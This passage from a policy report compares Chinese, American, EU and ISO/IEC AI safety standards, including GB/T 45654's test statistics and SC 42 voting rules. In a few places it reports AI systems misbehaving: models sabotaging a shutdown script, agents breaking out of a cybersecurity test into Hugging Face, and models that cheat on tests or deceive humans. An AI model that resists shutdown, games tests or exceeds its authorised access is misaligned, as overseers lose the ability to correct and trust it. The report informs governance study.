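TC260 dropped "radiological" from the American order's sentence and added missiles, which matches the categories in China's export controls. In the order, the sentence helped decide which developers had to report to the government, but the Chinese framework uses it to describe a risk and imposes no obligations. President Trump revoked the order four months after TC260 published its version.

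The order also required NIST to write a generative AI companion to its AI Risk Management Framework. The companion, published in July 2024, lists CBRN information as a risk, as TC260's framework did two months later. The American and Chinese standards bodies were therefore probably both drawing on the White House's order, which is another instance of Galton's problem.

### Comparison with NIST and the EU

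NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Its guidance for organisations has four parts: govern (assign responsibility for AI risks), map (work out where they arise), measure, and manage. Other governments have used the framework as a reference. Singapore and Japan, for instance, each worked with NIST on a "crosswalk", a table that matches items in their own guidance to items in the framework.

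NIST's and TC260's frameworks are both voluntary and organised around risk. NIST's describes a process each organisation can use to find its own risks, while TC260's lists the risks, pairs each with countermeasures, and gives separate advice to developers, service providers and users. Both call for AI to be safe, transparent, explainable and fair, but these terms were already widely used by then. China had endorsed the G20's AI principles in 2019, and those drew on principles from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

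The table sorts the main likenesses by how good the evidence of borrowing is.

| Chinese provision | Nearest foreign text | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of AI users' personal information (2026 proposal) | EU data protection law and AI Act, NIST framework, ISO/IEC 27701 | Documented, for principles |
| Weapons and non-experts (1.0) | Biden's 2023 order | Probable borrowing |
| Registration above a capability threshold (1.0) | Biden's 2023 order, AI Act | Probable borrowing |
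| Models that resist shutdown or cheat on tests (3.0) | Foreign experiments and incidents | Probable borrowing of evidence |
| Regulatory sandboxes (3.0) | AI Act | Probable borrowing from a common source |
| Voluntary risk framework (all versions) | NIST framework | Parallel |
| Five risk levels (2.0) | AI Act's risk tiers | Parallel |
| Human override and emergency stop (2.0) | AI Act, NIST framework | Parallel |
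| Labels on AI-generated content (GB 45438) | AI Act | Parallel, with China first |

The registration threshold is the weakest of the probable cases of borrowing. Version 1.0 proposed registering systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities" passed a certain level, which resembles the American and European computing thresholds. But TC260 gave no figure, so there is no arbitrary number to compare with theirs.

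Several features that China's standards share with the EU's AI Act have Chinese precedents. The Act bans some uses of AI, regulates others as high-risk and leaves most alone. Version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework grades risks from low to extremely serious, based on the application, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of use, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. China has long sorted computer networks into five levels of protection, a closer model for this grading than the EU's categories. China also began requiring labels on synthetic audio and video in January 2020, more than a year before the European Commission proposed the Act.

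Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new products under supervision, predate the AI Act. Britain's financial regulator opened a well-known one in 2016, and China's central bank began a similar scheme for financial technology in 2019. So although the AI Act requires sandboxes and version 3.0 recommends them, the Chinese drafters could have learned of the idea within China.

For the gravest risks, the closer European comparison is the code of practice for general-purpose models. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* covers risk assessment, safety frameworks, security and incident reporting. The European Commission published the code in July 2025, two months before version 2.0 of the Chinese framework, and both texts deal with weapons and loss of control. TC260 could have borrowed from the code, but it had already covered both subjects in 2024. The bigger difference is that a developer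 that signs the European code commits to assessing these risks and reporting on them, while the Chinese framework makes recommendations.

The best documentary evidence of alignment with foreign standards concerns privacy. At its spring 2026 meetings, TC260 discussed a proposed standard on the personal information of AI users. SESEC describes the proposal as aligned with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and AI Act, NIST's framework and the international privacy standard ISO/IEC 27701, and says it will help bring Chinese rules into line with global practice. SESEC's mission gives it some reason to stress the likeness. The alignment is also loose. The proposal shares the foreign texts' aim of protecting personal information, but one of its most concrete rules, that users must be able to opt out of having their data used for training in four clicks or fewer, is already in China's own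 GB/T 45654.

Version 3.0's accounts of misbehaving models closely resemble foreign findings, a kind of borrowing that a search for copied rules would miss. In 2025 Palisade Research, an American group, reported that OpenAI models had sabotaged a shutdown script. In July 2026 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and METR investigated the following month. In September TC260 published its description of models breaking out of tests and into real systems. If that passage refers to the Hugging Face case, Chinese guidance reflected an American failure about two months after it happened. That would count as learning, as Simmons and her co-authors use the term, whatever the drafters thought of American policy.

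### What GB/T 45654 measures

GB/T 45654, the text a company works through before registration, contains far more numbers than the frameworks do. It lists 31 types of risk in five groups: eight violations of "core socialist values", nine kinds of discrimination, five commercial violations, seven violations of other people's rights, and two failures of accuracy or reliability in sensitive services such as medical advice.

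The first numerical limit applies to sources of training data. A company must sample a source before and after collecting from it, and may not use the source if more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". The company must then filter the collected data before training, and the checks in Appendix B apply to the filtered data.

Appendix B sets out the whole assessment. The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks and updates it monthly. It also builds a bank of at least 500 questions the model should refuse and another of at least 500 it should answer. Testers then draw random samples.

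| Check | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type of data | 96% acceptable | 160 |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable | 2 in every 100 |
| Model outputs, by hand | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable | 100 |
| Model outputs, by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable | 100 |
| Questions to refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | 15 |
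| Questions to answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | 15 |

As a measure of average behaviour, the output test is reasonably precise. If a model's true failure rate is *p* and testers draw *n* questions, the standard error of the measured rate is:

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.1 × 0.9/1,000) ≈ 0.0095

That is just under one percentage point, and it is smaller still if the bank holds only 2,000 questions, since testers then draw half of it. A model that fails exactly 10 percent of the time passes about half of all such tests. One that fails 11 percent of the time passes about one in six, and one that fails 12 percent of the time passes about 3 percent. Few models that are clearly worse than the limit would pass by luck.

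The test is much less informative about rare, very harmful answers. Suppose a model gives usable weapons instructions once in every 10,000 risky prompts. A test of 1,000 such prompts would miss this about 90 percent of the time. Even a perfect score would only show, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.3 percent, or 3,000 bad answers per million.

The scoring also gives every failure the same weight, so a slur and a recipe for a nerve agent each lower the score by one point out of 1,000. None of the 31 risks is specifically about weapons. The closest is the promotion of terrorism or extremism, for which the question bank must include at least 50 questions. If a bank of 2,000 had only those 50, about 25 would appear in the sample, and a model could fail all 25 and still score 97.5 percent.

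The refusal test doesn't close the gap, because a model could answer every terrorism question in the sample and still pass. If a bank of 500 questions has the minimum of 20 on terrorism, a sample of 300 would include about 12, and the model may wrongly answer up to 15 questions in total. Elsewhere, the standard requires models to refuse obviously extreme questions without exception, but the test can't establish that they do.

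Another weakness is that the company writes the questions itself, and nothing in the output test requires them to be new to the model. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again, so a high score may partly show that the model has learned the bank. These faults are tolerable for everyday content moderation, because an average failure rate is roughly what a regulator wants to know, but they matter more if the same method is extended to weapons.

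Neither NIST's framework nor the AI Act contains the 5 percent limit or the 90 percent pass mark. CSET points out that some of the risk categories are familiar abroad, including algorithmic bias, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement. Western researchers also test whether models refuse too much. But the Chinese bank of questions that a model should answer must cover the country's political system, image, history and "heroic martyrs", so a chatbot that declines to discuss Chinese politics could fail.

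### Content control and frontier risks

Critics argue that standards like this one chiefly enforce political control. Sheehan and Singer, who take China's interest in frontier risks seriously, still call control over politically sensitive content the core driver of its binding AI rules and expect that to continue. The question counts in GB/T 45654 partly support this view. The minimums for each risk add up to 1,130 questions, including 400 for the group headed by core socialist values and 450 for discrimination. Some of those 400 concern terrorism, violence or pornography, which other countries also restrict, but others concern subversion, separatism and harm to the national image.

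One deletion also supports the critics. In a February 2024 technical document, TC260 told companies to pay attention to long-term risks, including AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. TC260 published the document days before the Beijing meeting of IDAIS, so the drafters can't have taken the clause from the red lines that scientists agreed there. When they turned the document into the national standard that companies now use for registration, they removed this clause, the passage closest to Western concerns about frontier AI, from the requirements. The likely reason is that it called for caution but gave assessors nothing to check.

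China is extending the same system to other dangers, which is the reply to the critics. It already has a committee that drafts quickly, companies used to keeping question banks, and a regulator that sees assessments of public chatbots. Adding a risk to the list would be easier than building such a system from nothing. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading AI risks. In spring 2026 its new working group discussed a mandatory standard for AI agents, which the CAC had proposed and China Mobile was leading. According to SESEC, the standard would require human intervention in high-risk operations, logs of the agent's actions, and an emergency shutdown. The group was also working on a mandatory standard for human-like companion services, with publication expected in 2027.

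Version 3.0 is not binding, but Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law describes it in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) as a benchmark that regulators may follow when they oversee products. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), an official at the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft the text, described a system of company self-assessment, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. That would partly address the problem of companies designing their own tests. But an official from the CAC's data and technology centre, another of the drafters according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), told CNR that regular professional testing for poisoned training data, hidden backdoors and weak safeguards was still missing.

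China's standards have extended furthest into frontier risks where those risks resemble ordinary product safety. An inspector can try out an emergency stop for an agent on a phone. Finding out whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen takes specialists and a comparison group, and a longer list of test questions would be a poor substitute. GB/T 45654 also covers only services offered to the public, so it excludes a model that a company uses only internally, even though that model could deceive its testers or speed up the company's own AI research before any customer sees it. At the spring meetings, some people objected to the agent proposal, saying that nobody had clearly defined an agent and that binding rules might come too early.

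## International standards bodies

Chinese, American and European experts draft standards together in SC 42, the joint AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC, and their countries then vote on the text. By contrast, all 41 organisations that drafted the Chinese national standard GB/T 45654 were Chinese. Companies in both China and the United States now hold certificates for one of SC 42's standards. But SC 42 has mostly written rules on how organisations should manage AI, and it has not set a test for whether a model is too dangerous to release.

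### From proposal to standard

Each country has one vote, which belongs to its national standards body. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) casts the United States' vote, and the Standardization Administration of China casts China's. The EU has no vote, but its member states each have one. Countries join either as participating members, which are expected to vote, or as observing members, which mainly follow the work.

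ISO/IEC (2026) set out the procedure in their Directives, a common rulebook that ISO (2026) scheduled to take effect on 5 October 2026.

| Stage | What happens | Time for replies | Condition for going on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A national body, or another entitled group, proposes a project and nominates its leader | 12 weeks, or 8 if shortened | Two-thirds of participating members voting are in favour, and at least five commit experts |
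| Working draft | Experts in a working group write the text | No fixed time | The group reaches consensus |
| Committee draft | National bodies comment, and the committee must respond to every comment | 8 to 16 weeks | The chair judges that members have reached consensus |
| Enquiry draft | All national bodies vote and may comment | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of participating members' votes are in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes are against |
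| Final draft | National bodies vote on a text that can no longer change technically | 6 weeks | Same as for the enquiry draft |

Blocking a draft is much easier than passing one. A draft fails if more than a quarter of the votes are against it, even if more than two-thirds are in favor. If all 49 participating members of SC 42 voted and nobody else did, 13 votes against would be enough to defeat a draft. Abstentions and votes against without technical comments don't count, so a government that disliked a proposal because of who made it would have to find a technical objection.

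ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition from an important part of the interests concerned. Their Directives require the chair to try to resolve such opposition but state that it is not a veto, so the chair may proceed if the attempt fails.

### Who takes part

SC 42 has 75 member countries and more than 800 experts, according to the *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) from its parent committee for information technology, ISO/IEC JTC 1. According to ISO, ANSI runs SC 42's secretariat, and an American, Wael Diab, is chair until the end of 2027.

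The plan lists 19 leadership posts. EU countries' nominees held six of them, Americans four, Japan's nominees three and a Chinese expert one, as head of the working group on computing methods. SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) says that China also heads the working group on data, where the plan names an American. The report came out three months after the plan, so that post may have changed hands. The report also says that China supplies the computing group's secretary, a post the plan doesn't list.

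Nationality is only a rough guide to whose interests an expert represents. Marta Janczarski heads the working group responsible for ISO/IEC 42001 as Ireland's nominee, but Faveri and colleagues list Janczarski as a national standards officer at Microsoft.

More than 100 Chinese experts take part in SC 42, according to SESEC, and they have led work on six published documents. Two are full international standards, two are technical specifications, which have a lower status, and two are technical reports, which only give information. One of the specifications, TS 8200, is the closest SC 42 has come to addressing loss of control. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (2024) describes it as a basic framework of principles and approaches for making automated AI systems controllable, including ways to observe a system's state.

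The European Commission takes part as a liaison organisation. It can comment and propose projects but not vote.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It specifies an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI work. Senior managers must adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems, decide how to handle those risks, and consider how the systems could affect individuals and society. It must also keep records, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality, testing and telling users about incidents, and the organisation must justify any it leaves out.

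To be certified, a developer that decides a model might help someone make a biological weapon would need to show an auditor that it had assessed the risk by its own written criteria and that a manager had approved the response. But the developer chooses the test and decides which results it will tolerate. Two companies could get the same alarming result and both keep their certificates, even if one cancelled the release and the other went ahead after a manager accepted the remaining risk.

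A certificate is still better evidence than a published promise, because an outsider has checked whether somebody is responsible for AI risks and whether the company follows its own procedures. But it falls well short of the "affirmative evidence of safety" that some treaty proposals reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues would require from developers.

Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft in the United States and Alibaba Cloud in China have announced certificates. Each certificate has a stated scope. The one Amazon announced in November 2024 covered four named services, not all of Amazon's AI.

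ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit against ISO/IEC 42001, including their competence in AI. Amazon and Anthropic got their certificates before it came out. In October 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) approved a joint group to write guidance on designing schemes that would assess AI systems themselves. This could eventually lead to certificates that cover AI systems more directly, but the guidance doesn't itself specify a test.

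### Bringing the text home

ISO and IEC members may republish any international standard as their own. ISO and IEC recognise three relationships between the two texts.

| Relationship | What the national text may change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | Language and minor editorial details | China's GB/T 45081, from ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Modified | Technical content, if the text identifies and explains each change | The same standard with a national definition of harm, marked as a change |
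| Not equivalent | Anything, without marking the changes; this does not count as adoption | China's GB/T 46347, which draws on ISO/IEC 23894 |

A country can adopt an international standard with a small change that removes its main requirement. Suppose the standard required developers to test models for help with biological weapons and to withhold any that exceeded a set threshold. A national committee could keep every clause but change "shall withhold" to "should consider withholding". Or it could define "harm" as content that is illegal under national law, so that the test would measure compliance with censorship rules rather than help with weapons. The national standard would have to declare the change, so a careful reader could find it, but an official who compared only the titles and clause headings of two countries' standards would probably conclude that both had the same rule.

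Chinese committees have recently borrowed more loosely from ISO and IEC. GB/T 46347, published in October 2025, takes its description of the risk management process from ISO/IEC 23894 but adds China's own risk levels and a numerical method for assigning them. SESEC describes it as neither an adoption nor a modification of the ISO/IEC standard.

A proposed Chinese standard on the risks of generative AI is a more surprising case, because China also leads the international project on the same subject, TS 25568. The main Chinese drafters, from Alibaba Cloud, contribute to both texts. They used the international draft's framework for the national standard, but an Alibaba Cloud expert told colleagues in December 2025 that the international draft's technical specifications were unlikely to be directly applicable in China. The planned changes were too extensive for the national standard to be even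 a modified adoption of the international one. Many of the Chinese experts present wanted to publish the national standard before the international text was finished.

So even a country that leads the drafting of an international text may not apply it at home. The framework moves easily between international and national standards, but China keeps the detailed requirements, which determine what a company must do, under national control. This also fits remarks at the same meeting by Yang Lei of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, who said China had once taken its AI testing methods from abroad and was moving towards a "closed-loop" system in which chips, models and testing would all be domestic.

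### Europe's own standards

CEN and CENELEC also reuse international texts. Ireland's standards body, NSAI, notes that many of the standards their joint AI committee is preparing to support the AI Act are adopted from ISO/IEC. These include ISO/IEC 22989, which defines the basic terms. When CEN and CENELEC publish a European standard, national bodies in more than 30 countries must adopt it unchanged and withdraw any conflicting national standard. These bodies therefore can't modify a text in the way described above.

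The European committee is writing its own standards for the Act's central requirements, largely because ISO and the Act treat risk differently. ISO generally defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which in a management standard are normally the organisation's own. The Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to consider its effects on people but lets the company decide what is acceptable, so a regulator has little to enforce. The committee has therefore drafted a separate quality management standard for the Act, prEN 18286.

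SC 42 and the European committee work together on some texts. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, they planned joint ballots on TS 22440, a series on the functional safety of AI systems. ISO has a general agreement with CEN on joint work, and IEC has one with CENELEC, but SC 42 listed using these agreements for AI among its challenges in both 2024 and 2025.

The Commission wanted the standards by April 2025. The work ran late, so in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to let drafts that passed the enquiry vote skip the final vote, and aimed to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. The 2026 changes to the Act then moved the start of the duties that these standards support. The date went from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. If CEN and CENELEC meet their target, companies will have about a year to prepare for the earlier deadline, minus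 the time the Commission takes to assess the standards and cite them officially. The standards cover high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. Frontier models themselves fall under the code of practice.

### Crosswalks

Faveri and colleagues cite a dataset of more than 1,400 standards on AI and related subjects. A company that sells in several countries can't easily run a separate compliance programme for each country, so standards bodies publish crosswalks, which are tables that match one framework to another. NIST drew up crosswalks with Singapore and Japan.

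NIST has published a crosswalk between its AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001. For example, NIST's framework asks organisations to document who is responsible for managing AI risks, which corresponds to clause 5.3 of ISO/IEC 42001, on roles and responsibilities. A company that has documented this for an ISO audit can reuse the document when an American customer asks about NIST's framework. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation has also matched its testing framework to ISO/IEC 42001. Since China has adopted that standard unchanged, a company can use it to relate American management requirements to Chinese ones.

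Two texts matched in a crosswalk cover the same subject but may require very different things. For example, a crosswalk could match a general instruction to test a model before release with GB/T 45654's 90 percent pass mark. Crosswalks save companies paperwork, but a long list of matches is poor evidence that two countries demand the same level of safety.

### The dispute over Chinese influence

American officials have complained for years that China tries to capture international standards bodies. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 claimed that Chinese companies trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance had influenced some international work on AI governance.

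Critics suspect that Chinese participants vote as a bloc. In their best-known example, Chinese internet users in 2018 accused Lenovo of disloyalty because it had supported an American-backed technology over Huawei's in an earlier vote on 5G, and the company's founder publicly defended its patriotism. The episode suggests that Chinese companies face pressure to vote together but don't always do so. Companies vote for themselves in the body that sets 5G standards, but in SC 42 China has a single vote, so Huawei and Alibaba have no votes of their own to coordinate.

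China would therefore need other countries' votes to form a bloc in SC 42. Developing countries make up about a third of the membership, and China has agreements on standards with many of them. If a third of the participating members always followed China, it would control about 16 votes, enough to block a draft but only about half the number needed to pass one. ISO and IEC circulate voting reports to national bodies and don't normally publish them, so outsiders can't easily check whether such a bloc exists. The EU's 27 member states are at least as well placed to form a bloc.

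China has more weight in the working groups, where experts write the text, than in the country votes that follow. Roughly one in eight experts in SC 42 is Chinese, while China has one vote in 49. A 2026 rule change may also reward coordination, because when several people want to head a working group, the post goes to the candidate with the most votes, according to the Japanese standards bodies (JISC/JSA, 2026). In a close three-way race among 49 voters, 17 votes could be enough.

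China's 2024 guidelines set a target of taking part in at least 20 international AI standards by 2026. SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026) reports that TC260's new study group will help prepare Chinese proposals. In June 2026 an industry ministry official urged experts on AI agents to align with international standards and promote Chinese ones abroad, according to SESEC's *Summary of China's SAC/TC28 Standards Week of 2026* (2026). China is also active in SC 42's parent committee, where a Chinese expert chairs the subcommittee on brain-computer interfaces, according to SESEC's *China Hosted Second Plenary Meeting of ISO/IEC JTC1 in 2025*.

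For SC 42, however, the evidence fits ordinary participation by China better than capture. China had one leadership post in the 2025 plan, or three if SESEC is right, while Ireland had four. The chair, who is American, judges whether members have reached consensus, which is probably the most discretionary power in the procedure. Critics have a better case for watching individual projects, especially TS 25568, because a project's leader has a large say in the early drafts. Other countries can still comment on the text and vote it down.

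### Slow drafting and missing tests

The standard periods for voting and comment add up to 38 weeks. The committee and the central offices are allowed up to 50 more weeks in total to prepare, circulate and publish the text, not counting the time it takes to write it. ISO and IEC cancel a project that has not reached its final vote within 36 months, though they can grant one extension of up to a year. A committee can save time by publishing a technical specification instead of a full standard, and a draft that needs no technical changes after the enquiry vote can skip the final vote.

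AI can change a lot in the three years that a standards project may take. In September 2024, SC 42's testing group was still discussing whether to propose a standard for red-teaming language models. In April 2026, Singapore put forward ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarking and red teaming for generative AI, according to Indiplomacy (2026). If that project used its full 36 months, the final vote would come in 2029. The working group on computing methods has a "potential AGI related topic" on its roadmap, at least five years away, where AGI means AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.

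SC 42 published eight documents in the year to September 2025, covering impact assessment, auditors, data quality (two documents), bias, explainability, environmental effects and the benefits of AI. None of them sets a test for dangerous capabilities, probably in part because most of the 75 member countries have no frontier developer and their companies mainly need help with buying and using AI. Publishing such a test would also be a problem, because anyone can buy an ISO standard. If a standard contained questions about making pathogens, developers could train on them, which would soon make the test useless, and the questions might help an attacker. SC 42 could instead standardise the test's design, including the comparison group and the scoring, while laboratories kept the questions secret.

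The leaders of the international bodies have put more emphasis on social questions. In December 2025, ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union issued a joint statement in Seoul. ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025) describes the statement as a commitment to human wellbeing. According to ANSI's *International Standards Organizations Issue Seoul Statement on AI Standards* (2025), the three bodies' pledges include paying more attention to the social side of technology and to human rights.

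### American policy in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration distrusts much international work on AI but wants to lead the standards bodies. Its Action Plan criticised international organisations for promoting burdensome regulation, and told American officials to use their position in those bodies to support innovation and counter authoritarian influence. In June 2025 the Commerce Department made American dominance of international AI standards one of CAISI's goals. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations, but not from ISO. ISO's American member is ANSI, a private organisation, so American companies can continue to take part even when their government loses interest.

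NIST is also trying to speed up the process and gain an early say in it. Under its "zero drafts" pilot, it collects comments and writes a draft before the formal procedure begins, so that a committee can reach consensus sooner, as ANSI (2026) explained in its newsletter for Chinese readers. Whoever brings a complete draft has an advantage, since everyone else must argue for changes to it. In February 2026 CAISI launched an initiative on standards for AI agents, partly to promote American leadership in international bodies. The same year, China published its own guidance on how agents should connect with one another. If both countries bring finished texts on agents to SC 42, each will have companies that already build to its version and don't want to change.

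## Trade and market access

A large market's rules can spread abroad without the agreement between rival countries that SC 42 needs to publish a standard. Foreign companies must follow the rules to sell there, and some then find it cheaper to follow them everywhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels effect" in a 2012 article and developed the idea in a 2020 book.

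Bradford sets out five conditions for the effect. The right-hand column applies them to frontier AI.

| Condition | Why it matters | Frontier models and the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Large market | Companies comply because leaving would cost them more | Most leading American developers sell in the EU |
| Regulatory capacity | Officials must be able to write workable rules and punish breaches | The AI Office is new, and under the Act's timetable the Commission could fine model developers only from August 2026 |
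| Strict rules | A company that meets the strictest rule usually meets the others too | The EU requires risk assessments that US federal law leaves voluntary |
| Inelastic targets | Customers can't easily move out of the regulator's reach | Europeans won't emigrate to use a chatbot, but a developer can launch late in Europe |
| Non-divisibility | Making one version costs less than making two | This depends on the rule |

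*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) applies the theory to the first draft of the AI Act. It distinguishes a *de facto* effect, in which companies follow an EU rule in countries that don't require it, from a *de jure* effect, in which another government writes a similar rule into its own law. Only a change in the law can raise the minimum safety standard for all companies. A company that voluntarily follows a European rule in the United States can stop when its costs change, and its American competitors don't have to follow the rule at all.

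### One version or two

Suppose an American developer has a model that complies with a strict European rule. The rule bars certain virology papers from the training data and requires the developer to monitor users' questions about biology. The developer also has 100 million users in countries with no such rule. It can sell them the strict version, which costs *c* per user to monitor and loses *r* in sales to less restricted rivals, or it can spend *d* on building, testing and maintaining a second version. With *q* users outside the EU, it sells one version everywhere if:

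*c·q* + *r* < *d*

The table gives invented figures, in millions of dollars a year. It leaves out the cost of complying in Europe because the developer pays that either way.

| Cost | One strict version | Two versions, separately trained | Two versions, differing only in a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring outside the EU, at $0.20 a user | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Sales lost outside the EU | 30 | 0 | 0 |
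| Second training run | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Second round of tests and paperwork | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Telling customers apart and maintaining both versions | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| **Total** | **50** | **100** | **20** |

If the European rule governs training, the developer saves $50 million by selling the strict version everywhere. But if the regulator accepts a filter that blocks dangerous answers in place of clean training data, the developer no longer needs a second training run. Two versions then cost $20 million, so the developer turns the filter off outside Europe. Even with separate training, two versions would be cheaper if the strict model lost more than $80 million in sales.

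Siegmann and Anderljung call a split during data collection or training "early forking". It is expensive because the developer pays twice for the most costly part of the work. Late forking can cost almost nothing. After the EU revised its rules on driver assistance in 2018, Tesla used a software update to limit its autopilot in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. A company can just as easily use customers' internet addresses to decide whether to tell them they are talking to a chatbot. It can also vary answer filters, age checks and limits on who may use a feature in this way.

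Whether a rule requires changes early or late in a model's development can shift as techniques improve. Siegmann and Anderljung note that developers might meet a rule against biased models either by collecting new data or by adjusting a finished model, and that adjusting the model is much cheaper. If developers learn to remove virology knowledge reliably after training, they will find it easier to apply a rule about that knowledge in only one market.

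Safety testing is hard to limit to one market, because once a developer has tested whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, it can use the result in every other country with almost no extra work. Security is also hard to limit to one market, because a thief needs only the least protected copy of a model. But European law can't make the developer act on a bad test result in other markets, so the developer could withhold the model in Europe and release it in the United States without breaking the rules in either place. Market pressure can therefore spread a test method much more easily than a pass threshold.

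Companies can also release the same model at different times in different markets. A developer can launch in the United States first and in the EU three months later, after finishing its European paperwork. It loses some European sales but doesn't have to build a second model.

The calculation leaves out reputation, which can give companies a reason to apply the same standards everywhere. Siegmann and Anderljung note that consumer groups criticised Nestlé for selling more hazardous products in some developing countries, and suggest that AI companies are especially exposed to such complaints because the press and their own employees watch them closely. Companies have less reason to apply rules everywhere when those rules need a lot of staff. Facebook reportedly had between 15,000 and 35,000 content moderators in 2021, and the cost of extending such work to every country would rise almost in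 proportion to a company's users.

### The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

The AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Article 53 requires developers to document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 also requires developers of the most advanced models to reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the models from theft and evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. Most of these extra duties concern testing and security, and such rules are hard to confine to one market.

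Developers can sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply. Kroet (2025) reported in August that some 26 companies were among the first to sign. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

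Meta refused to sign the EU code of practice, and the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign it, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, three of the leading Chinese developers, are not on the Commission's list of signatories. The Act still applies to them and to Meta when they offer models in the EU, but they can expect closer scrutiny than signatories. Open-weight developers are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless their model counts as one of the most advanced.

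This looks like a strong Brussels effect on American companies and a weak one on Chinese companies, though the effect on American companies is easy to overstate. OpenAI and Anthropic had published safety frameworks in 2023, before the code existed, and its drafters drew on industry practice. Where the code matched what these companies already did, the European market didn't change their behaviour. The code probably did make it harder for them to drop their commitments, since backing out would also raise legal questions in Europe.

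By the end of July 2026, about 190 organisations had signed a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, according to the CADE Project's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. That code is relevant to far more organisations, so the difference between the two counts doesn't measure enthusiasm for safety. Labels are a clear example of late forking, because a signatory can easily leave them off outside Europe.

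The 2026 delay to the Act's high-risk duties affected the rules that Siegmann and Anderljung had thought most likely to spread through company practice, such as those for medical devices and systems that manage workers. Until those duties apply, companies have little reason to build a compliant product for Europe that they could also sell elsewhere, and foreign governments have no results to learn from. The delay left the Act's transparency rules to take effect on 2 August as planned, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). It also did not cover the duties for general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025.

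### Governments that copy

Siegmann and Anderljung describe four ways in which an EU rule can enter another country's law. The other government may admire the rule, or encounter it in international negotiations. Companies that already follow it may lobby for it at home so that domestic competitors bear the same cost. Or the EU may make trade conditional on the other country adopting it.

Researchers predicted that China would borrow more from EU law than the US federal government would, because Chinese legislators had already used European laws on chemicals, hazardous substances in electronics and labels for genetically modified food as models. China's 2021 law on personal information protects citizens from companies in much the same way as the EU's data protection law, but does little to restrain the state. The prediction has been less accurate for AI safety. TC260's documents share some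 features with the AI Act, but many of these have Chinese precedents, and China has no law with duties like those in Article 55 of the Act.

The forecast for Washington was more accurate. Tanner and colleagues note that the executive order of June 2026 rules out mandatory licensing or approval before release. American companies have also given the lobbying route little support so far. Siegmann and Anderljung found only one EU rule that had demonstrably spread through lobbying, a voluntary scheme for environmental management. The US government has complained about the European AI code instead of copying it.

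Market access gives American and Chinese regulators very little leverage over each other's companies. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, so Chinese regulators can't require them to meet GB/T 45654 as a condition of market access. Foreign technology companies that sell in China often make a separate product for that market, so Siegmann and Anderljung doubted that multinationals would spread Chinese rules to other countries. The EU is the one large market where American and Chinese frontier developers both compete, so the missing Chinese signatures matter more than their number suggests.

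### What trade law requires

The World Trade Organization (WTO) Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade limits how far a country may use product requirements to keep out imports. It binds the United States, China and the EU. The agreement distinguishes technical regulations, which are compulsory, from standards, which are voluntary. China's GB 45438 is a technical regulation, and GB/T 45654 is, at least formally, a standard.

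A World Trade Organization (WTO) member must notify other members of a planned technical regulation that could significantly affect trade if the regulation departs from international standards or no such standard exists. It must do so while it can still change the text, and it must take comments into account. The comment period is usually 60 days. The EU notified its draft AI Act in November 2021, nearly three years before the law entered into force, which gave American and Chinese officials an early text and a formal way to object to it. The duty generally does not cover voluntary codes.

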